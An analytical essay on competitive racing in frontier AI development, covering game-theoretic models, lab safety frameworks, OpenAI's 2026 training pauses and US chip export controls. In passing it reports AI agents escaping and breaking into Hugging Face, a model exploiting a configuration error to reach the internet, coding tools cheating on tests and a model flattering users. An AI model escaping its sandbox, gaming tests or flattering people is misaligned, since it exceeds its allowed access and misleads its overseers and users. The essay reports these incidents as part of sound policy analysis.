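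This result weighs against having rivals inspect each other, but it assumes that teams choose once and cannot react to what they see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time. When each company can hide its newest models for a while, slowing down together becomes harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Inspectors would probably learn both how strong a rival is, which can encourage corner-cutting, and how it is behaving, which can support restraint.

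### The case that restraint serves the superpowers

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. The paper grants two assumptions to people who want the United States to build superintelligence first: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

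Three dangers follow:

- A rival would have reason to attack the unfinished project, as MAIM assumes.
- An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid improvement needed for such an edge would make that more likely.
- The few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else at home, so an American victory might end American democracy.

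They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide the project, which is unlikely to work with data centres that large. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, because any non-negligible chance of these disasters makes both countries prefer joint restraint. (In their table of payoffs, read in the usual order, restraint is best even against a racing rival. Two entries seem to be the wrong way round, since their text describes an ordinary trust dilemma.)

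This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that states care most about survival. In the worked example, even with a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing alone yields 35 and joint restraint only 20, because winning is worth much more than a safe stalemate. A government that wanted only security would value winning and a stalemate equally, and the threshold would fall to zero. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a strong reply to someone who wants to race in self-defence, but a weaker one to someone who wants to win.

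Even a government that wants only to survive might race if it distrusts its rival enough. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. The United States then builds, since that is the smaller risk. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the choice, so verification would not have to be perfect.

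*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a similar argument. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no such risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the states' capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, how uncertain the technology is, and C, which measures how bad a loss of control would be relative to the benefit of a safe win.

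Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Both states race if C is below about 1.6. They are in a trust dilemma if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and each pauses even if the other races if C is above 8.9. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30% halves the lower threshold to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect, because neither state can then be confident that racing would succeed.

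In these formulas, "pause" is a misleading name for slow, careful development. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence. The formulas therefore support pacing better than they support the moratorium in the paper's subtitle. Holding back against a racing rival can also be the better choice here, though it never is in the worked example, because the careful state may still finish first, and its caution then protects everyone.

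Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns researchers and the public, who do not decide whether a superpower races.

### Whether the winner would dominate

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that any state could use AI to dominate a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not been able to force the Kim regime to give up its weapons. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AI would not allow the United States or China to conquer the other.

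AI could remove this protection only by making a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence possible. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, with no way to rehearse. The defender could respond with decoys, hide weapons abroad, or keep missile submarines in an inland lake, where enemy ships could not reach them. Even a brilliant weapon design would need factories, and people to make thousands of decisions about how to build and use it.

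Fearon allows that AI might give a country smaller advantages, such as helping China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He does not know whether one country could suddenly gain the ability to shut down another's military networks. His argument is about conquest and coercion, but a government might fear economic dependence on a rival even if it felt safe from invasion.

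If Fearon is right, restraint becomes easier. If winning is worth only 30 in the worked example and losing does no harm, the threshold falls from 20% to about 8%. At a 30% risk, a government then needs to be only 27% sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 72%. An AI too weak to defeat a nuclear power might also do less damage if people lost control of it, which would raise the threshold again, but it would return to 20% only if a catastrophe were a fifth as bad as before.

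One objection is that a superintelligence might do things nobody has thought of. Fearon answers that if we can imagine it having any power whatsoever, racing makes little sense either, because people could not trust even their own government with it. *The Manhattan Trap* gives a similar warning about American democracy.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that governments act on what they believe about the race, whether or not it is true. An unfounded fear of a disarming strike could as easily provoke a race as an attack.

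*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* collects company leaders' statements about the risk of catastrophe. Amodei and Elon Musk have put it at 10% or more. Altman says it is "not zero", and Hassabis says it is probably "non-negligible". Xi Jinping has mentioned the loss of control in a speech. A 10% risk would justify racing in the worked example, but it would be enough to make an agreement stable if a safe stalemate were worth nothing and catastrophe were more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Most of these views come from company heads, and Trump, who has more power over American policy, does not share them.

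If two governments disagree about the risk, the less worried one tends to determine the outcome. Suppose Beijing believes the risk is 30% and Washington believes it is 5%. If China shows restraint, Washington's expected payoff is 42.5 from racing and 20 from restraint, so Washington races. Beijing expects this and races too, although it would have kept an agreement. New evidence of danger therefore helps most if it persuades the more sceptical government and each government knows that the other has accepted it. The company heads' worries do little to support an agreement between states unless their governments share them.

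### How a lead changes the choice

In the version of *Racing to the Precipice* where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the level of hostility between teams, capped at full safety. At maximum hostility, a team whose lead is half the capability it would have to give up for full safety accepts a 50% risk of disaster. If its lead is at least as large as that full amount, it takes no risk. The risk is greatest when the teams are equally capable.

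A lead restrains the state that is behind less than the state that is ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, suppose one state is ahead by slightly more than the boost a state gets from racing, and the winner still takes everything. The leader then pauses, whatever its rival does, once C passes about 1.4, but the rival keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the leader pauses, and the laggard tries to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause and neither has to trust the other, whereas evenly matched states need trust until C reaches 8.9. A clear lead therefore helps if both sides see a very large danger, but if the danger is moderate, the laggard keeps racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a similar pattern among its players.

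The leader's choice also directly affects the danger, because the leader sets the pace of the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh build their model around this effect. Two companies each choose a speed between zero and the maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. When it is high, pacing remains stable but constant racing does not, because a leader can gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

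In the worked example, joint racing stays stable at any risk below certainty because the example assumes that one racer is enough to create the full danger, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone. This assumption is fair for a country that is behind but poor for one that is well ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising the speed of safety research from half to three quarters of the maximum speed of AI development halves the risk needed to make pacing stable. But if AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader may race forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. They wrote the model for companies that maximise profit, but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

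### Why states might race even at high risk

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because states value relative strength above safety. Domination by a rival looks immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI seems to lie in the future. The paper's formula defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down alone loses. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so no increase in that risk could change the result. This may fairly describe how some officials think, but it does not show that they are right.

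Ash gives a different reason. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its rival can retaliate if it does use them. With superintelligence, Ash argues, building it and using it are the same act, so a country that learns of a rival's project too late cannot respond. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on punishment afterwards. It is less serious if rivals can detect a project while it is under way, as MAIM requires.

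Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the most developed argument that a higher risk does not deter racing. Two states are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AI is aligned, gets most of its value, V. The other gets a share S. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same ruin. The expected cost of ruin is therefore the same for leader and follower, and it cancels when a state compares the two positions. A state prefers to deploy first once

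V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

where π is the chance that the AI is aligned. The size of the ruin is absent from this condition, but it does affect whether deploying is worthwhile at all. With invented numbers, let I be 10, S zero, π 80% and the ruin 100. A state would deploy to beat its rival once AGI was worth 12.5, although deploying has a positive expected value only above 37.5. If the ruin were 1,000, the second figure would rise to 262.5 and the first would not move. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region".

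The cancellation is correct, and it also occurs in the worked example, where racing is better at any risk below 100% if the rival is certain to race. The disagreement is about whether the rival is certain to race. Tan argues that the model of Abraham and colleagues describes the period before a race, when both countries can still choose restraint, while this one describes a race already under way. But a country that is racing can still slow down if its rival will too. The result applies most clearly to the last moments before deployment, when there is no time to check what the other side is doing, and this is a reason to make agreements early.

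A second part of the argument is harder to answer. Suppose each state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Each then expects a greater chance of ruin if the rival deploys first, so a worse catastrophe now gives it more reason to race. If ruin means a loss of 1,000, believing that one's own AI is five percentage points less likely to cause it adds 50 to the value of going first. Both states can believe this, though at least one must be wrong. Concern about safety can therefore speed up a race among people who trust only themselves, and Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

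Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. OpenAI paused its training after its agents escaped in July 2026, but that was one company reacting to its own accident. The paper's remedies change the payoffs by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable and by adding a binding promise to share the prize. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, AGI must be worth twice as much as it would without sharing before a state rushes to deploy it. If the follower gets half, the reason to rush disappears, but the states would have to agree to that split while each still hoped to win everything.

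## Whether companies and governments do speed up because of rivals

The models of racing show what a company or government would do if it cared mainly about finishing ahead. Real behaviour is harder to interpret, because a laboratory might release an AI system early in response to a rival's recent release, but it might also have impatient customers, better tools or quicker tests. People inside the laboratories often blame competition. They know far more than outsiders do, but this explanation also makes their own choices look unavoidable.

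### Shorter tests

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage's first example of corner-cutting is that companies gave outside testers much less time in 2025 than two years earlier. He doubts that better procedures explain the whole change, because companies with better procedures should also fix more known faults before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people caught Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools cheating on coding problems.

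This is suggestive, but other things changed too. Models could do more in 2025 than in 2023, so there were more faults to find. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives another reason for quicker tests. OpenAI explains that it could now improve a model without a major new training run, so it built automated tests to keep up with more frequent changes. Competition may well be why it makes changes so often. But Brundage describes a trend across the industry and does not link any shortened test to a particular rival's release. Proving that link would require a company's internal schedule showing how long it had planned to test and why it stopped sooner.

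Brundage also counts weak security as corner-cutting. RAND researchers found that frontier companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state hackers, while the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A company without rivals might neglect security too, but good security takes time, and delays hurt more when a competitor is close behind. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stricter protections caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

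### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading companies have each published a safety framework that sets out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Brundage says that by 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others did.

OpenAI's version, from April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day. Two companies that both followed such a rule could not push each other to lower their safeguards, since neither would do so until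 the other had released something less safe. But one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The third version dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

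In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons that were not directly about competitors: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. (RAND considers its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".) Competition still makes the testing problem worse. Trials of whether a model helps people do dangerous biology take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end. A company without rivals could have waited for the results.

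Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company revised again in July, is the clearest dated case of competition weakening a safety commitment, but it does not show that Anthropic trained or released anything sooner. In the policy, the company worries that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened, so it was reacting to what its rivals might do. Later that year it delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, although a written pledge no longer required it to.

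Anthropic still promises some protections whatever other companies do. It also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it aims to follow when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A player in a trust dilemma would behave this way, and the result depends heavily on what happens when companies can't see what their rivals are doing. In that case, OpenAI would keep its safeguards, because its clause applies only once a rival is known to have released something less safe. Anthropic could carry on without the stricter measures, because it could not be confident that its rivals were following them.

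Competitors can also copy one another's caution. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and takes some credit for this. The timing is consistent with that claim but does not prove that either company was following Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have now begun to require such frameworks by law, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate one in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. A company might drop a voluntary commitment because of a rival's behaviour, but that behaviour would not release it from a legal duty.

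### Pauses during a race

Competition leaves companies some choice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its frontier work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

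OpenAI's second reason to slow down was Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in. On August 7 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and its framework required stronger safeguards before it could continue developing the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Some of the largest planned training runs were still on hold on August 18, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and it released Astra in September.

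That month another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

Accounts of the first pause differ in emphasis. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically, and that it also pointed to Astra. The difference matters because a written rule can slow a company before something goes wrong, while an accident slows it only afterward. Astra's case is some evidence that such rules work. OpenAI kept a promise that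 delayed its work, and in its two posts about the slowdown it never mentioned the clause that might have let it relax its requirements. It is now rewriting the framework, which no longer suits models this capable (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

The pauses lasted 25 days in total, and even a complete stop of that length would use up only about a quarter of a three-month lead. OpenAI also accepted a lasting demand on its computing power, since its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much as the model use it watches. Nobody outside the company can tell how long it would have paused without competitors. It might have restarted because the safeguards were ready, or because competition made further delay too risky.

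### What the laboratories' leaders said

That summer, leaders of the labs, some of whom had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, said publicly that they could not do much more alone. Altman said that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. He thought no lab's work on alignment and monitoring was good enough to justify scaling at full speed for much longer.

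Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him but said the company was trying its best.

These statements are good evidence that people at the frontier feel pressure from rivals, but weaker evidence that the companies have no choice. Pachocki's admission carries some weight because it reflects badly on his employer. The claim that nobody can slow down alone is more convenient, since it makes the problem somebody else's responsibility. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of calling for safety in public while lobbying against it, citing OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside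 audits. A company might oppose a badly written audit law in good faith, but one that wanted rules to bind its competitors would have good reason to support a workable version. OpenAI's own pauses also suggest that a company can slow down alone, even if not for long.

### The race as an argument against rules

In Washington, China has become a standard reason not to regulate AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight because it believes this will help it win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that America might otherwise lose to China. The measure did not become law. OpenAI and Google also cited global competition when they advised the government that year. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026)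 adds that President Trump, soon after taking office, revoked President Biden's order imposing basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies.

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to develop AI faster makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, if the rules seriously slow innovation, and if going faster makes a country safer. He rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Companies report that well-designed rules can make development easier, and research on environmental regulation generally finds small effects on competitiveness. Removing safeguards also helps terrorists and hostile states obtain dangerous capabilities.

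The second reply raises a problem for anyone who thinks deregulation is driving the race. If sensible safety rules barely slow innovation, removing them would barely speed it up. Deregulation could then make AI more dangerous without making it arrive much sooner. This would not apply to rules meant to cause delay, such as Amodei's waiting period. Emissions standards changed which cars companies built but were not meant to delay engineers' work, so we can learn little from them about rules that are.

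It is also unclear how much rivalry contributed to the deregulation. The Biden administration already saw AI as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how some of its officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and how American policy came to focus on denying China chips. Yet that administration also introduced the reporting requirements that Trump later removed. Under Trump, David Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The two administrations faced the same rival but reached opposite conclusions about safety rules, so something else, such as ideology or lobbying, must explain part of the difference.

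Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, suspects that lobbying is part of the reason politicians talk of a race. Over about two years, the laboratories went from talking about benefiting all of humanity to warning that China might develop advanced AI first. Werner thinks these warnings help them avoid unwelcome regulation and win public money for infrastructure. The laboratories could have had such motives and still been right about China, but the motives make politicians' talk of a race poor evidence of how strongly the rivalry itself pushes politicians.

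Rivalry has a more direct effect when a government cites it as a reason to reject a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026 that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". His argument holds only if China is pursuing the same goal, or is at least able to reach it first.

### Whether China is racing for the same prize

Colin Kahl of Stanford University argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the two countries are in several contests rather than one. They are competing over the best models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology the rest of the world uses, and over putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

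Kahl thinks the United States is ahead in frontier models and much further ahead in compute, with American companies holding about 70% of the world's supply and Chinese companies about 10%. China could lead in spreading cheaper, slightly less advanced systems around the world and in building AI into machines. Kahl therefore expects a lasting division in which each country is stronger in different areas and neither clearly wins. He thinks American sales of H200 chips make this more likely.

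China's industrial policy fits this picture. An essay in American Affairs argues that Chinese leaders sincerely believe AI's long-term benefits will come from applying it widely, and have organised many parts of the state around that goal. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the companies building China's most advanced models work on civilian uses and have little or no connection to the armed forces. The essay also suggests that officials in Beijing know the American theory of decisive advantage but have probably not thought through its implications.

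But China might also emphasise applications because it lacks the chips to compete at the frontier. A government with a tenth of the world's compute would sensibly focus on applications whether or not it wanted to build superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Anthropic supports chip controls, so Clark was not neutral, but he may be right. How Chinese laboratories use any additional American chips will be better evidence of their aims than plans written during a shortage. If they use most of those chips to train ever larger models, Kahl's account of two different paths will be less convincing.

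The Chinese state's aims also differ from those of Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are catching up with the leading American models, and Kahl considers the difference already marginal for everyday tasks such as drafting and translation. These companies might keep improving their models quickly for commercial reasons even if no Chinese leader wanted to build superintelligence. So Bessent could be right that China would not pause but wrong about the reason.

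American policy may also change what China wants. Werner describes a feedback loop in which warnings about Chinese dominance lead to American restrictions, and the restrictions persuade Beijing that it must catch up. After the United States restricted chip exports, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. This sequence fits Werner's theory, but the fund was the third such round of state investment in a decade, so China had wanted its own chips for some time. The controls probably made that need more urgent but are unlikely to have created it.

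### Companies against companies

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In the United States, the race among companies seems to affect the day-to-day pace of frontier development more. The country's leading laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and they would compete for the same customers and researchers even if Chinese AI development stopped. The conditions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies concern other AI developers without singling out China, and Coxon complained about the contest between two American companies.

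A company would have strong reasons to hurry even without rivals, because it has to earn back an enormous investment in data centres and AI now does more of its research. METR's time horizons have recently grown much faster, although many of the same companies had already been competing for years. AI's growing role in research explains that acceleration better than competition does, unless competition also became much fiercer.

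Rivalry between states affects frontier AI development in the United States mostly by influencing what governments allow. It gives officials a reason to reject rules that would slow every American company at once. Such rules are the obvious solution when no company wants to stop first. Rivalry may affect China's pace more directly, through chip controls and the state funding meant to overcome them.

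A domestic rule could therefore slow the main commercial race without China's consent, but only until Chinese laboratories caught up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. By the formula for how much delay a lead allows, that gap would permit only two or three months if China did not slow down too. The real lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

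## How far government measures can change the pace

A government can try to change the pace of AI development by changing the supply of chips, electricity and researchers, the main inputs, or by regulating what companies may train and release. The best evidence is on chip controls, because the United States has restricted chip exports to China for four years and customs agencies record chip shipments.

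### What the chip controls restrict

In October 2022 Washington began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines that make them. It has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for the more powerful H200, up to half the number sold to American customers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s, or the equivalent of nearly 900,000 counting chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the resulting policy as sending mixed signals about American aims.

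China seems to have received far fewer chips than the cap allowed. Nvidia sold it $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family products in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, those sales come to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the cap.

Chinese companies have also trained models on American chips in other countries, such as Malaysia and Thailand. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's units of chip performance. It is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction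 of what a frontier laboratory uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, except to American companies' own data centres there. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports another exception, for systems that online retailers and social media companies use. This exception may be hard to police, since Alibaba is an online retailer that also trains some of China's best models.

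### What the controls have done to China's compute

Export controls only partly explain why China has just a tenth or so of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

The effect of a single rule change is easier to estimate. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* found that sales at the cap of 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. Epoch AI's figures suggest a much smaller increase. *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had compute equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to add the equivalent of 880,000 more in 2026. An H200 does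 about as much arithmetic as an H100 (its main advantage is memory), so sales at the cap would increase that total by about 30%.

Epoch AI reports that the world's new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, the 30% increase in compute would take three and a half months and the 250% increase about 16. Refusing to sell the H200s would therefore delay China's compute growth by between three and a half and 16 months. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, since Chinese companies have other ways to get compute, and compute is only one input to progress.

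Smuggling is one way around chip export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and news reports about chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other counts sellers on China's grey market and multiplies by how much each sells. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because the authorities and journalists might be detecting anything from a tenth to four fifths of the trade. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

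Customs records also suggest the trade is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

If the US government enforces its new rule against renting cloud compute to Chinese companies, it could take away more Chinese compute than a successful campaign against smuggling would. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be remotely using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is about as large as the best estimate for smuggling, and nearly all of this renting was legal until November. But nobody knows how much Chinese companies were renting before the rule, so its effect will be hard to measure.

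### What the controls have done to the lead

The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The gap has narrowed on hacking skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the recent open-weight models it tested, which were Chinese, match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

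The controls may be working even though the lead is shrinking, because it might have shrunk faster without them. Critics, however, see the shrinking lead as evidence that the controls have failed. In 2025 the Cairo Review pointed to DeepSeek's models and Huawei's chips as signs of how hard it is to slow China down, and reported that Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, had more or less admitted that the controls had not worked.

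America's lead in chips might also matter less than expected because Chinese companies learn from American models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models". The committee wants tougher policies, so it has a motive to emphasise this, but training on a better model's outputs is a well-known technique. If the committee is right, tighter limits on chips would not affect part of China's progress, and better protection of American models might do more to preserve America's lead in AI.

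### Whether the controls create a rival industry

The main long-term objection is that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as American controls tightened. After the H20 restrictions interrupted Nvidia's official sales, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

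Half of that market is still a small amount of compute. Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and each is much less powerful, so Epoch AI expects their total computing power to be less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* gives almost the same figure for 2026 and projects a fall to 2% in 2027, even under generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

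SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic estimate of what Chinese factories could make, at tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if they used all their advanced capacity for this. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a processor needs fast memory to be useful for AI, and Huawei is short of it. China's memory makers are expanding, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to start shifting by 2028 from scarce memory to weak processors. The restrictions on chipmaking machines help keep the processors weak, since Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's can.

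The objection is therefore much stronger over twenty years than over five. If the most dangerous stage of AI development comes before 2030, Chinese factories will probably not have replaced the chips that the controls block by then. If it comes in the 2040s, the controls may have helped to create a competitor that Washington can no longer cut off.

None of this slows the frontier while American laboratories lead it. The controls might even speed it up a little, if chip factories are at full capacity and chips denied to China go to American buyers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), which examines this possibility, estimates that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million H200s. That many would have only about 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, so the effect on American laboratories would be small.

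### Limits on everyone's compute

To slow frontier AI development, the United States would have to limit the compute available to its own laboratories, for example by capping the size of training runs or refusing permits for data centres. The effect would depend on how much AI progress comes from compute rather than better methods.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of better methods and more compute in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Growth in compute contributed even more to progress over that period.

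Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models grows fourfold a year, and that better methods halve the compute required every eight months, which is equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase a year. Measured in doublings, compute accounts for about 57% of the combined growth and methods for 43%. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, capability would still advance at about 43% of its old rate. A time horizon that had doubled every 3.6 months would then double every 8.4 months.

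Methods might not keep improving as before, though, because researchers need compute to test them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the efficiency gains it could explain came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the model used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker), spending on compute also drives improvements in methods, so growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute.

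The table gives the doubling time of the time horizon under each assumption.

| Growth of training compute | Methods improve as before | Methods slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Twofold a year | 5.0 months | 7.2 months |
| None | 8.4 months | Growth stops |

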